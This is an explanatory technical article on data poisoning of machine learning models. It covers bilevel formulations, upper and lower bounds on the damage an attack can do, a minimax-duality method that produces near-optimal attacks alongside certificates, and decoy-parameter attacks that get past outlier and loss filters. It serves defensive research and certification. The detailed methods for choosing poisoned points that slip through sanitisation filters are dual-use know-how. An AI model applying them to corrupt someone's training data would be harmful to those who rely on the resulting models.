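# Provable optimality guarantees for data poisoning attacks on machine learning models

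## What it means to prove that a poisoning attack is optimal

The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of a machine learning model's training data by inserting or modifying samples. The earliest published cases date from 2006, when researchers misled software that generates detection signatures for computer worms, and 2008, when others padded spam with long runs of words from legitimate mail. A spam filter trained on the padded messages began to block legitimate mail.

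Most research on poisoning is experimental. Researchers design an attack, run it and report how far the model's accuracy fell. A few attacks have also been proved optimal, meaning that no other attack under the same rules could do more damage, or could reach the same goal with fewer poisoned points. Such proofs are most obviously useful to defenders. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, point out that the space of possible attacks is nearly limitless, so a defence that survives every known attack may still fail against a new one. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, made the stronger argument that experiments cannot establish security at all, because they measure what happens on average rather than what could happen.

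### Training as minimisation

The thing under attack is the learner, the training procedure that turns a dataset into a model. A dataset $D$ consists of pairs $(x, y)$, where $x$ is a list of numerical features (the word counts of an email, say) and $y$ is a label (spam or not). The model has adjustable parameters $\theta$, and a loss $\ell(\theta; x, y)$ measures how badly the model does on one pair. For a linear classifier with labels $-1$ and $+1$, a common choice is the hinge loss, $\max(0,\, 1 - y\,\theta^\top x)$. It is zero when the model puts the point on the correct side with some margin, and it grows linearly from there. The learner picks the parameters that minimise

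$$L(\theta; D) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D} \ell(\theta; x, y) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2 .$$

The last term, the regulariser, penalises large parameters, and $\lambda \ge 0$ sets how heavily. The hinge loss gives the support vector machine (SVM), the logistic loss gives logistic regression, and squared error gives ridge regression. Regularisation limits the influence of any single training point, but Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) found in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* that more regularisation can make the learner easier to attack.

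All three of these losses are convex in $\theta$, and nearly every optimality proof for poisoning leans on that. A function $f$ is convex if its graph never rises above a straight line drawn between two of its points:

$$f((1-\gamma)u + \gamma v) \le (1-\gamma) f(u) + \gamma f(v) \quad \text{for all } u, v \text{ and } 0 \le \gamma \le 1 .$$

Convexity is useful because it makes every local minimum a global minimum. *Convex Optimization* (Bubeck, 2014) proves this as follows. Let $u$ be a local minimum of a convex function $f$, and let $v$ be any other point. For small enough $\gamma > 0$, $f(u) \le f((1-\gamma)u + \gamma v) \le (1-\gamma)f(u) + \gamma f(v)$, where the first inequality holds because $u$ is a local minimum and the second because $f$ is convex. Subtracting $(1-\gamma)f(u)$ from both ends and dividing by $\gamma$ gives $f(u) \le f(v)$.

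Convexity also makes minima easy to recognise. A smooth function has zero gradient at any minimum away from a boundary, but a point with zero gradient need not be an extremum, as *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) notes. It may be a saddle, where the function rises in some directions and falls in others. If the function is convex, a point with zero gradient is always a global minimum, because the graph never goes below any of its tangents, and the tangent at that point is flat.

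With constraints, the minimum may lie on the boundary of the permitted set, where the gradient need not be zero. The test is then whether the objective slopes downward in any permitted direction; at a minimum, it does not. The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions express this for equality and inequality constraints. Rosenberg's *Extreme Abridgement of Boyd and Vandenberghe’s Convex Optimization* shows that, for a convex problem with differentiable functions, any point that satisfies the KKT conditions is optimal. The zero-gradient and KKT conditions are called first-order optimality conditions.

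A convex function can have a flat bottom with many minimisers, but a strongly convex function has exactly one. A function is strongly convex if subtracting some positive multiple of $\|\theta\|^2$ leaves it convex. The regulariser above gives the learner's objective this property whenever $\lambda > 0$. The dataset then determines the trained model, so the damage a poisoned dataset does is a well-defined number. Training a neural network has no such unique solution. Sums of convex functions are convex, so the learner's problem stays convex whatever points the attacker adds.

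### What the attacker may do, and to what end

The weakest attacker can only add points to the training set. Steinhardt and colleagues assume this attacker because deployed systems collect new data all the time, whereas changing old records requires breaking into the system first. Stronger attackers can alter existing data. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) formalizes two such attacks. In the bounded version, the attacker picks up to a fixed number of training points and may shift each feature and the label by no more than a set amount. This is called a clean-label attack if the labels must stay the same, and label flipping if only the labels may change. In the substitution version, the attacker replaces up to a fixed number of points with arbitrary points from a bounded domain.

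NIST gives a natural example of the clean-label restriction. Anyone can submit a file to a malware-analysis platform, but the file's label comes from anti-virus signatures or other outside methods.

Goals vary as much as powers do:

- An indiscriminate attack, which NIST files under availability, lowers accuracy across the board.
- A subpopulation attack aims at everyone who shares certain features.
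- A single-instance or targeted attack aims at one input, or a handful.
- A backdoor attack makes the model misclassify any input that carries a chosen trigger pattern, which requires control over test inputs as well as training data.

Most of the proofs concern indiscriminate attacks, and most assume an attacker who knows the clean data, the loss, and the training procedure. This assumption is deliberately unrealistic. An attacker who knows less has no additional options, so an upper bound on the damage a fully informed attacker can do also applies to less informed attackers.

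### The attacker's problem

Put together, the attacker who adds points faces this problem:

$$\max_{D_p}\; J(\hat\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_p \subseteq F, \quad |D_p| \le \varepsilon n, \quad \hat\theta = \operatorname*{arg\,min}_{\theta}\, L(\theta;\, D_c \cup D_p).$$

- $D_c$ is the clean data, $n$ points that the attacker leaves alone.
- $D_p$ is the poisoned data, the only thing the attacker chooses.
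- $\varepsilon$ is the attack budget as a fraction of the clean data; 0.03 is a common value in experiments.
- $F$ is the feasible set, from which every poisoned point must come. It may hold all legal inputs (pixel values between 0 and 1) or only those that pass the learner's outlier filter.
- $L$ is the learner's training loss, and $\hat\theta$ is the model that minimises it on the combined data.
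- $J$ is the attacker's objective, for instance the error of $\hat\theta$ on clean test data.

An attacker who alters points instead of adding them chooses a whole dataset $\tilde D$ from the permitted alterations of $D_c$, and $\tilde D$ replaces $D_c \cup D_p$. The rest of the formulation stays the same.

This is a bilevel problem, one optimisation inside another. The attacker can influence $\hat\theta$ only by choosing data, and evaluating a choice requires solving the inner problem, which means training a model. For a targeted attack, $J$ can be the loss on the chosen input, computed with the label the attacker wants it to receive. The outer problem is then also a minimisation, which the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) calls the "min-min" form. Another survey, *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), treats the other poisoning methods it covers as heuristics for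 the same bilevel problem, which is generally intractable to solve exactly.

Many outlier filters compute their thresholds or class centres from the combined data, including the poisoned points. The feasible set $F$ then depends on $D_p$, so the attacker can choose poisoned points that loosen the filter they have to pass. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore distinguish fixed defences, where $F$ does not depend on $D_p$, from data-dependent ones, for which proofs are much harder to obtain.

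### Lower bound, upper bound and gap

The maximum of the attacker's problem, $V$, is the most damage that any permitted attack can do. $V$ is unknown at the outset, but it can be bounded above and below.

A lower bound is cheap. Take any permitted $D_p$, train the model and measure $J$; since $V$ is the maximum over all attacks, it is at least this large. An upper bound is a different kind of object. It is a number $U$ with a proof that no permitted attack exceeds it, including attacks that nobody has thought of yet, and no quantity of experiments will produce one. With both in hand,

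$$J(\hat\theta_{\text{found}}) \;\le\; V \;\le\; U .$$

The optimality gap is the difference between the proved upper bound on $J$ and the value the attack achieves. The attack and the bound together form a certificate of optimality. The certificate is exact if the gap is zero, which means the attack is optimal, and approximate otherwise. For example, if $J$ is test error and the gap is 0.02, another attack may do better, but by at most two percentage points. When the attacker wants to reach a goal with as few points as possible, a successful attack gives an upper bound on the number of points needed, and the theorem must give a lower bound.

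One way to get an upper bound is brute force. If the attacker may only flip labels, there are finitely many attacks, and trying them all finds the best one. This is practical only for tiny budgets. Among 100 points, there are about 3.9 million ways to flip four labels, but 1.2 billion ways to flip six. Another way is relaxation, which replaces the attacker's problem with an easier one that permits everything the original permits and more. The easier problem's maximum can't be smaller than $V$, so it serves as $U$.

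Sosnin and colleagues use relaxation inside a general-purpose optimisation solver. Every feasible solution the solver finds is a working attack, and no attack can exceed the bound it computes from relaxations. $V$ therefore lies between the value of the best attack found and the bound, and the solver narrows this gap as it runs. On Halfmoons, a synthetic dataset with 100 training points, the solver closed the gap within its one-hour limit for up to five flipped labels. For six or more, it ran out of time and returned a valid upper bound and an attack of unknown quality.

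### An example in full

A learner estimates the mean of 100 clean numbers, which lie between 0 and 1 and have a mean of 0.4. An attacker may add five numbers in the same range and wants to make the estimate as high as possible.

This fits the bilevel form. The learner minimises $\sum_i (\theta - x_i)^2$, which is strongly convex in $\theta$, so setting its derivative $2\sum_i(\theta - x_i)$ to zero gives the unique minimum, the average of the points. The attacker's objective is $J(\hat\theta) = \hat\theta$, the budget is five points and the feasible set is $[0,1]$.

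The clean numbers sum to 40. If the attacker places all five numbers at 1, the estimate becomes $45/105 \approx 0.429$, which is the lower bound. For the upper bound, let the five numbers be $p_1, \dots, p_5$. None exceeds 1, so

$$\hat\theta = \frac{40 + p_1 + \dots + p_5}{105} \le \frac{45}{105} .$$

The bounds agree, the gap is zero, and the attack is optimal. Nobody had to search through the alternatives.

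Without the range limit, five numbers equal to $B$ give $(40 + 5B)/105$, which grows without bound as $B$ increases. A larger $B$ beats any proposed attack, so no attack is optimal. The same is true with only one added number. Less obviously, there is also no optimal attack if the rules allow every number below 1 but exclude 1 itself. The tightest upper bound is still $45/105$, and attacks can get arbitrarily close to it, but none reaches it.

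So "optimal" has a meaning only once the feasible set and the other ingredients are specified. With a budget of ten numbers instead of five, the best result is $50/110 \approx 0.455$. If the attacker may replace five clean numbers rather than add five, the best attack is to overwrite the five smallest with 1s. The result then depends on how small those numbers were, and reaches 0.45 if all five were zero.

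Changing the learner has a larger effect. Suppose it reports the median. With 105 numbers, the median is the 53rd smallest. At least 53 clean numbers are no larger than the 53rd smallest clean number, so the poisoned median can't exceed that value. Adding five 1s reaches this limit. An optimal attack therefore exists with or without a range limit, and adding five numbers at a million produces the same median as adding five 1s.

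The objective needs the same care in real problems, because a proof for one objective does not automatically hold for a similar one. Koh and colleagues define the attacker's goal as error on a fixed test set. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (Suya, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines an optimal attack by the error rate over the whole distribution the clean data came from. Steinhardt and colleagues prove their bounds for a training loss that stands in for test loss.

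Kloft and Laskov studied a similar attack on a detector that stores the average of past network traffic and flags anything farther than a radius $r$ from it. The attacker wants the detector to accept a particular malicious input, so they add points that the detector accepts and that move the average towards that input. If the average has weight $n$, an added point $x$ moves it by $(x - c)/n$, where $c$ is the current average. The detector only accepts $x$ within distance $r$ of $c$, so no accepted point can move the average by more than $r/n$. A point at distance $r$ from $c$, on the line towards the malicious input, achieves this maximum.

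The number of points the attacker needs then depends on how much past data the detector retains. If the weight $n$ stays fixed, each point moves the average by $r/n$, so the number of points is proportional to the distance. If the detector retains all past data, $n$ keeps growing, each step is shorter than the last, and the number of points grows exponentially with the distance.

### Claims that resemble optimality

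Many attacks follow the gradient of $J$ uphill until it vanishes or no permitted step increases $J$. This is convergence to a stationary point, which need not be a global optimum. Local optima are guaranteed to be global when minimising a convex function, but the attacker is usually solving a different kind of problem. In the example with five added numbers, suppose the attacker wants to push the mean away from 0.4 in either direction. The objective is $(\hat\theta - 0.4)^2$, which equals $((S-2)/105)^2$, where $S$ is the sum of the added numbers. From any start with $S$ below 2, gradient steps drive all five numbers to 0 and stop there, displacing the mean by 0.019. That point satisfies every first-order condition, yet five 1s would displace the mean by 0.029. At $S = 2$ the gradient is exactly zero, although the attack does not move the mean at all.

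A proof that an attack converges to a target model guarantees that the attacker can approach that target, but not that the target is the best one. In *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020) let the attacker choose target parameters in advance and prove that their attack brings a convex learner ever closer to them as the number of poisoning points grows. They take the target from an earlier heuristic and leave open which target would be best. For example, an attacker who aims for a mean of 0.42 can reach it exactly with five numbers that sum to 4.1, and still fall short of the highest achievable mean, 0.429.

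Certified robustness gives an upper bound on the damage from poisoning without giving an attack that comes close to it. Deep Partition Aggregation, one of the certified defences that NIST lists, splits the training data into disjoint parts, trains a model on each and has the models vote. One added point can change at most one vote, so a wide enough margin proves that a given number of added points cannot change the prediction. The bound may be far higher than the damage any attack could do. On the small problems that Sosnin and colleagues tried, earlier certification methods guaranteed only that test accuracy would be at least 0%, which is true of any model.

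Finally, an attack can succeed in experiments without being proved optimal. Koh and colleagues raised the test error of a spam classifier on the Enron email dataset from 3% to 24% by adding 3% poisoned data, despite outlier filters. That is an impressive lower bound on the damage an attack can do, but a later attack may do more. On the IMDB film-review dataset, Steinhardt and colleagues raised error from 12% to 23% with 3% poisoned data. A year later, Koh and colleagues reached 29% with the same share, though against different filters.

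Weak attack results are also hard to interpret. Suya and colleagues (2023) ran four leading attacks on undefended linear classifiers, again with 3% poisoned data. The strongest raised error by more than 30 percentage points on Enron but by less than 4 on two pairs of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. On most datasets the four attacks did about equally well. The digits may be inherently robust, with the attacks already close to the maximum possible damage, or all four attacks may miss the same better one. Running the same attacks again cannot show which explanation is right, but an upper bound on the damage any attack could do would establish the first if it were close to the measured damage.

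## A bound and a matching attack from minimax duality

Steinhardt and colleagues devised a method that computes an upper bound of this kind and, in the same run, produces an attack that comes close to it. It applies to learners that discard outliers and then minimise a convex loss on the remaining points. The method is fast because it replaces the attacker's real objective, loss on clean data, with the learner's training loss. The attack is provably near-optimal for this surrogate objective. Whether it also does close to the most possible damage on clean data depends on how well the surrogate tracks the real objective, which varies a lot between datasets.

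### From test loss to a single payoff

The learner separates two classes and uses two filters. The sphere filter discards any point farther than a radius $r_y$ from $\mu_y$, the centroid (average) of its class. The slab filter looks only at the line between the two centroids, and discards a point that lies too far from its own centroid along that line. A point survives if it passes both tests:

$$\|x-\mu_y\|_2 \le r_y, \qquad |\langle x-\mu_y,\; \mu_y-\mu_{-y}\rangle| \le s_y .$$

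In the basic version of the method, the filters use the true centroids, which no real learner knows. Steinhardt and colleagues call this an oracle defence. The attacker cannot change its feasible set $F$, and an attack that succeeds even against this defence gives reason to worry about real filters. After filtering, the learner minimises its total loss over all parameters with $\|\theta\|_2 \le \rho$, a cap that acts as the regulariser.

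Let $C(\theta)$ be the average loss on the $n$ clean points, and let the attacker add $\varepsilon n$ poisoned points. The attacker wants high loss on test data. Three substitutions lead from there to something computable:

- Clean training loss $C(\theta)$ replaces test loss. This is an approximation.
- The loss on the poisoned points is added to $C(\theta)$. Losses are never negative, so the total can only go up, and this substitution is a true upper bound.
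- The learner keeps all its clean data, including points that the filter would have discarded. This is an approximation too.

The result is the minimax loss:

$$M = \max_{D_p \subseteq F}\; \min_{\|\theta\|_2\le\rho}\; \Big[\, C(\theta) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_p} \ell(\theta;x,y) \Big].$$

The inner minimum is there because the learner trains by minimising the quantity in brackets. The bounds therefore assume that training finds the global minimum. With a non-convex loss, an attacker might steer training into a local minimum where the combined loss exceeds $M$, and Steinhardt and colleagues say that their bounds would then be invalid.

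Both approximations hold only under certain conditions. To justify using training loss in place of test loss, the paper cites a theorem under which the two differ by at most $\rho R\,(\sqrt{4/n} + \sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/2n})$, with probability $1-\delta$, where $R$ is the largest length of a feature vector. The theorem covers every permitted $\theta$ at once, which is necessary because the attacker influences which $\theta$ the learner ends up with. For a dataset of 13,007 images, the bracket is about 0.03 at 95% confidence, so the guarantee is informative only if $\rho R$ is small, meaning the model is tightly capped. The filter's thresholds in the paper's illustrations sit at the 70th percentile of the clean data, so a real learner would discard many clean points. This is harmless only if those points barely affect the model.

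The substitutions produce a game with a single payoff. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, a 2022 paper, treats poisoning as a Stackelberg game, in which one party moves first and the other responds. The two parties usually have different objectives, but if both use the same loss function, the game becomes zero-sum, meaning the attacker's gain is the learner's loss.

### Swapping the order of play

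In $M$, the attacker moves first and the learner responds. If the learner instead has to commit to some $\theta$ before the attacker picks the worst points for it, the value of the game is at least $M$, because moving second can only help the attacker. To prove this, take any poisoned dataset $D_p$ and any parameters $\theta'$. The learner's minimum loss on $D_p$ is at most the loss of $\theta'$ on $D_p$, which is at most the loss of $\theta'$ on the dataset that is worst for $\theta'$. This holds for every pair, including the attacker's best $D_p$ and the learner's best $\theta'$.

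The reversed game is much easier to solve. Once $\theta$ is fixed, the losses of the poisoned points simply add up and no point affects any other. The attacker's best move is to find the single worst point in $F$ and use it $\varepsilon n$ times. The attacker then achieves

$$U(\theta) = C(\theta) + \varepsilon \max_{(x,y)\in F} \ell(\theta;x,y),$$

and $M \le U(\theta)$ for every permitted $\theta$, however badly chosen. The tightest bound comes from minimising $U$.

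That is a convex problem, because the loss is convex in $\theta$ for each fixed point $(x,y)$ and the maximum of any collection of convex functions is convex. At any parameter setting on the line segment between two others, the function that is largest there lies on or below its own chord between those two settings, and that chord lies on or below the chord of the maximum. $U$ is therefore convex for any feasible set $F$, whether it is a ball, a grid of whole-number word counts or a list of twelve files.

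The shape of $F$ affects how hard the worst point is to find. For an SVM, the worst point with label $y$ minimises $y\,\theta^\top x$, which is linear in $x$. With the sphere and slab filters, this minimisation is an easy convex problem, solved once per label.

### Computing the bound and the attack together

The algorithm starts from $\theta_1 = 0$ and runs for $T = \varepsilon n$ rounds, one for each poisoned point. In round $t$ it does the following:

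1. Find the point $(x_t, y_t)$ in $F$ with the highest loss under the current model $\theta_t$.
2. Compute $U(\theta_t)$, and keep the lowest value seen so far as $U^*$.
3. Add $(x_t, y_t)$ to the attack.
4. Move $\theta$ a small step downhill on $C(\theta) + \varepsilon\,\ell(\theta; x_t, y_t)$, scaling it back if its norm would exceed $\rho$.

Training the learner on the clean data plus the $T$ collected points gives a combined loss $A$. Since these points are a real attack, $A \le M \le U^*$.

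The proof that $A$ and $U^*$ are close comes from online learning, the study of learners that must commit to a decision before they see what it costs. Such a learner faces loss functions $f_1, \dots, f_T$ one at a time and picks $\theta_t$ before $f_t$ is revealed. Its regret is how much worse it did than the best single choice in hindsight:

$$\mathrm{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(\theta_t) - \min_{\theta}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(\theta).$$

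Here, take $f_t(\theta) = C(\theta) + \varepsilon\,\ell(\theta;x_t,y_t)$. Two facts do all the work. The algorithm chose $(x_t,y_t)$ as the worst point for $\theta_t$, so $f_t(\theta_t) = U(\theta_t)$. And because $\varepsilon/T = 1/n$, averaging the $f_t$ over all rounds gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(\theta) = C(\theta) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell(\theta;x_t,y_t),$$

which is the learner's combined loss on the clean data and the finished attack. Its minimum over $\theta$ is $A$. Dividing the regret by $T$ therefore gives

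$$\frac{\mathrm{Regret}(T)}{T} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} U(\theta_t) - A \;\ge\; U^* - A,$$

since an average is never below the smallest of its terms. The optimality gap is at most the average regret.

That calculation holds without convexity, but for convex losses, standard algorithms guarantee that the average regret shrinks towards zero. With a well-chosen step size, the regret bound that Steinhardt and colleagues state gives an average regret of at most $\rho G/\sqrt{T}$, where $G$ is the largest gradient during the run. Quadrupling the number of poisoned points therefore halves the guaranteed gap. The guarantee can be weak on a small dataset, since 3% of 1,800 training points is only 54 rounds. But $A$ and $U^*$ are both known at the end of a run, so anyone can check the actual gap.

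### An optimal attack that does no damage

A one-parameter example shows how much the surrogate can differ from the attacker's real goal. Every clean point has $x = 1$ and $y = +1$. The model is a single number $\theta$, the loss is the hinge loss, and $\varepsilon = 0.3$. The attacker may choose any $x$ between $-1$ and $1$ and either label.

The clean loss is $\max(0, 1-\theta)$. The worst poisoned point has a loss of $1 + |\theta|$, which for positive $\theta$ means, for instance, $x = 1$ with the label $-1$. So

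$$U(\theta) = \max(0,\,1-\theta) + 0.3\,(1+|\theta|).$$

For $\theta$ between 0 and 1, this equals $1.3 - 0.7\theta$, which falls as $\theta$ grows. Above 1 it equals $0.3(1+\theta)$, which rises. For negative $\theta$ it exceeds 1.3. The minimum is therefore 0.6, at $\theta = 1$.

The attacker places all the poisoned points at $x = 1$ with the label $-1$. The learner then minimises $\max(0,1-\theta) + 0.3\max(0,1+\theta)$, whose minimum is again 0.6 at $\theta = 1$. The two bounds agree, so $M = 0.6$ and the attack is exactly optimal.

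The algorithm finds this quickly. With 100 clean points, a step size of 0.5 and a cap of $\rho = 2$, it evaluates $\theta = 0$, 0.35, 0.7 and 1.05 in its first four rounds, which give bounds of 1.3, 1.055, 0.81 and 0.615. After that, $\theta$ stays close to 1 and equals 1 in round 11, where the bound reaches 0.6.

But at $\theta = 1$ the clean loss is zero, and the model classifies every clean point correctly. The entire 0.6 is loss on the poisoned points ($0.3 \times 2$), which the model does not fit. As long as $\theta$ is below 1, increasing it reduces the clean loss at a rate of 1 and raises the poisoned points' contribution to the loss at a rate of at most 0.3. The learner therefore always ends up with $\theta$ at 1 or above, where the clean loss is zero. So the bound is 0.6 even though no attack can cause any clean loss, including the one with a perfect certificate.

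The bound is still true, and a defender who relied on it would merely be too pessimistic. It is less useful to an attacker, because the surrogate is reliable only when the learner ends up fitting the poisoned points, so that nearly all of the combined loss falls on clean data. Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, avoid the problem by maximising clean training loss itself. But the attacker and the learner then no longer share an objective, so swapping the order of play doesn't help.

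### Images that resist and reviews that don't

Steinhardt and colleagues ran the method on SVMs for two image datasets. MNIST-1-7 has 13,007 images of the digits 1 and 7, and Dogfish has 1,800 images of dogs and fish, each described by 2,048 features from a neural network. The researchers added up to 30% poisoned data with the oracle filters in place.

On both datasets, the attack's combined loss matched the upper bound, as the theory predicts. A misclassified point has a hinge loss of at least 1, so a bound on average hinge loss also bounds the error rate. Even at 30% poison, the certified error was at most 7% on MNIST-1-7 and 10% on Dogfish. The highest test error any attack achieved was 4%.

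Except at small budgets, the SVM fitted the poisoned points almost perfectly, so the clean loss nearly reached the bound as well. This is the opposite of the hinge-loss example. Steinhardt and colleagues think the SVM could fit the poisoned points because any point that passes these filters is easy to fit without spoiling the rest of the model. The exception for small budgets matters because an attacker who controls 1% or 3% of the data is more plausible than one who controls 30%.

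They also compared their attack with two older ones. Flipping the labels of copied clean points was too weak, and gradient ascent on the test loss appeared to get stuck in local optima. On MNIST-1-7, their own attack put most of its points around a single spot on the boundary of the feasible set.

Text is harder because the features are word counts, which must be whole numbers. Steinhardt and colleagues dropped this requirement to compute an upper bound, which remains valid under the relaxation. For the attack, they needed points that correspond to possible documents. An integer-programming solver found approximate solutions for the Enron emails, which have about 5,000 distinct words. The solver could not handle the IMDB reviews, which have 89,527, so the researchers solved the relaxed problem and randomly rounded the result.

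On both text datasets, this left a large gap between the bound and the attack, so there is no proof that the attack that raised IMDB test error to 23% with 3% poison is near the maximum. Their explanation for its success is that IMDB has a huge number of irrelevant words, which enlarge the feasible set without moving the classes further apart. On MNIST-1-7, the classes are far apart and the filters leave little room for poisoned points.

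All these bounds require access to the clean data. Steinhardt and colleagues present the method as a way to assess a defence at the design stage, using datasets known to be clean, not as a guarantee for a deployed system whose data may already be poisoned.

### Filters fitted to poisoned data

If the learner estimates the class centroids from the combined clean and poisoned data, the feasible set depends on the attack, and the method no longer guarantees a matching attack.

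The guarantee relied on assembling the attack from points chosen in different rounds. Any collection of permitted points is a permitted attack when $F$ is fixed, but not necessarily when the filter is fitted to the data. Suppose the clean data has a mean of 0, the attacker adds 30% as many poisoned points, and the filter rejects anything farther than 1 from the mean of all the data. Placing every poisoned point at 1.3 moves the mean to $0.3 \times 1.3 / 1.3 = 0.3$, so the points are exactly 1 away and pass. They also pass if they are all at $-1.3$. But with half at 1.3 and half at $-1.3$, the mean stays at 0 and the filter rejects all of them. Two feasible attacks can therefore have an infeasible average, so the set of feasible attacks is not convex.

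Letting the attacker move second still gives an upper bound, since that step never needed convexity. But the attacker's best response is no longer a single point, because some poisoned points may be there only to move the centroids. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore treat the attack as a probability distribution $\pi$ over points and define

$$\tilde U(\theta) = C(\theta) + \varepsilon \max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\pi}\big[\ell(\theta;x,y)\big],$$

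where $\pi$ may only use points that pass the filter $\pi$ itself produces.

For a two-class SVM, they show that the best $\pi$ needs at most four distinct points. Two poisoned points of the same class that both have positive hinge loss can be merged at their weighted average. This doesn't move the class centroid, and the total loss stays the same because the hinge loss is linear there. The merged point also still passes the filter. Two points of the same class with zero loss can be merged in the same way, so each class needs at most one point of each kind. If the weights of the four points are known, the problem depends only on inner products between seven vectors: the four points, the two clean centroids and $\theta$. A semidefinite program, a type of convex problem whose unknown is a matrix, can then find the best locations.

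The weights are not known, so Steinhardt and colleagues sample them at random many times and keep the best result. Random sampling can miss the true maximum, in which case the computed value of $\tilde U$ is too low, so this value is an estimate of an upper bound and not a proved one. For the attack, they draw points from each round's distribution and keep the most damaging sample, but they do not prove how close it comes to optimal.

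The results show how much the defense had depended on the oracle. With up to 5% poison, MNIST-1-7 remained safe, with a worst-case training loss of 0.12. With 30%, the attack raised test error from 1% to 40%, compared with a certified maximum of 7% under the oracle filters. Test error on Dogfish rose from 1% to 22%. On MNIST-1-7, the attack put nearly all its weight in one place, which shifted the centroid of one class and rotated the slab. The slab then accepted points on the far side of the other class, well outside the original feasible set.

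### Decoy parameters and the improved attack

Koh and colleagues took the attack further and tested it against five filters, all fitted to the poisoned data:

- the sphere filter, which they call L2;
- the slab filter;
- a loss filter, which trains a model on all the data and removes the points it fits worst;
- an SVD filter, which finds the few directions that account for most of the data and removes points that stick out of them;
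- a nearest-neighbour filter, which removes points far from their fifth-nearest neighbour.

Each filter removes 5% of each class. Koh and colleagues ran the filters one at a time and scored each attack by its result against the most effective one, because the attacker may not know which filter the learner uses.

They found the same flaw in the original attack as in the hinge-loss example. With a small budget, the points that maximise combined loss may be ones the learner does not fit, so the clean loss stays low. Such points also have a conspicuously high loss, which is what the loss filter detects. Against that filter, the original attack reached only 10.0% test error on Enron, even after they improved its rounding.

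Their repair is to choose in advance a model that would be bad for the learner, which they call decoy parameters. To make one, they take test points that the clean model fits poorly, flip their labels, add several copies of them to the clean data and train on the result. The decoy should do badly on test data but still fit the clean training data fairly well. If it fitted the clean data badly, the learner would have better options and a few poisoned points could never make it settle there. The attack then runs as before, with one more constraint on every poisoned point:

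$$\ell(\theta_{\text{decoy}};\, x, y) \le \tau .$$

Each round now picks the point that is worst for the current model among those that the decoy fits well. Training on such points can move the model towards the decoy. If it does, test error rises and the poisoned points have low loss, so they pass the loss filter. Koh and colleagues set $\tau = 0.25$, generated dozens of decoys for Enron and 18 for IMDB, and kept the most damaging result.

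This min-max attack produced the test errors of 24% on Enron and 29% on IMDB with 3% poison, whichever filter the learner used. On Enron it did slightly better than the paper's other two attacks: the KKT attack, which solves directly for points that would make the learner adopt the decoy, and the influence attack, which follows the gradient of the test loss. The min-max attack also chooses its own labels, so it extends easily to more than two classes. On the full ten-digit MNIST dataset, it raised error from 7.5% to at least 13.7%.

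The attack can also work when the attacker has some details of the learner's training wrong. When the learner used a tenth of the regularisation the attacker had assumed, test error on Enron with the sphere filter still reached 22%. The attack is more sensitive to such mismatches with the loss filter, which substantially reduced the damage when the learner trained with a different loss function or made only a single pass through the data.

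The optimality guarantee is weaker for this attack than for the original. For a fixed filter and a fixed decoy, the extra constraint makes the feasible set smaller, and the duality argument still applies. The attack is then near-optimal, for the surrogate objective, among attacks whose points the decoy fits well. It may not be near-optimal among all attacks that pass the filters, and the decoy is chosen heuristically. Koh and colleagues leave open whether decoys could also tighten the upper bound, and whether the method can certify filters such as the loss filter.

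Koh and colleagues concentrated on Enron and IMDB partly because the earlier bounds from Steinhardt and colleagues had shown that no attack with so small a budget could do much damage on MNIST-1-7 or Dogfish when the sphere and slab filters were in place.

### Later uses of the bound

Since every $\theta$ gives a valid bound, one can skip the optimisation and plug in a convenient one. In their 2023 study of linear learners, Suya and colleagues use the model trained on clean data, $\theta_c$. They measure the width of the feasible set along that model's weight vector and show that no attack can raise the error rate above

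$$C(\theta_c) + \varepsilon\,\big(1 + \text{width}\big)$$

for the hinge loss, where $C$ now means the average over the whole clean distribution. This needs no algorithm, but it is looser. In the one-parameter example, the width is 2 and the formula gives $0.3 \times 3 = 0.9$, compared with a minimax loss of 0.6. Suya and colleagues note that some other model might give a tighter bound.

The formula helps explain why datasets differ so much in their vulnerability to poisoning. A dataset should resist poisoning if its classes are well separated, which keeps the clean loss low, and if the feasible set is narrow. Relative to the width of the feasible set, the classes in MNIST-1-7 are about twenty times as far apart as those in Enron, which is consistent with attacks doing much less damage on MNIST-1-7. Suya and colleagues describe this as a correlation and leave open whether it is causal. When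 they added sphere and slab filters to the Enron classifier, the ratio of separation to width rose from 0.01 to 0.11, but the best attack still drove test error to 28.8%, compared with 34.8% without filters.

Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning*, adapted the algorithm to learners with a fairness constraint, which requires two groups of people to have roughly equal error rates among people with the same true label. They added the difference in error rates to the training loss as a penalty. This difference depends on the whole dataset, so the poisoned points no longer contribute independently, and finding one worst point no longer works. They therefore approximated each point's contribution by the difference that would result if the attacker used only copies of that point.

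For this modified objective they prove the same theorem, that the gap is at most the average regret. But the fairness penalty is not convex in $\theta$, so the average regret is guaranteed to be small only under further conditions. A more robust finding, from their experiments, is that the attack did more damage to fair models than to unconstrained ones, even though the attacker could only select points from a pool of genuine data, with or without changing their labels. The attack mostly added points from the smallest group with that group's rarest label, and the learner then gave up accuracy on the majority to keep the error rates equal. *Towards Fair Classification against Poisoning Attacks* (2022) uses a similar alternation between finding the worst point and updating the model, but measures the fairness violation on clean data only.

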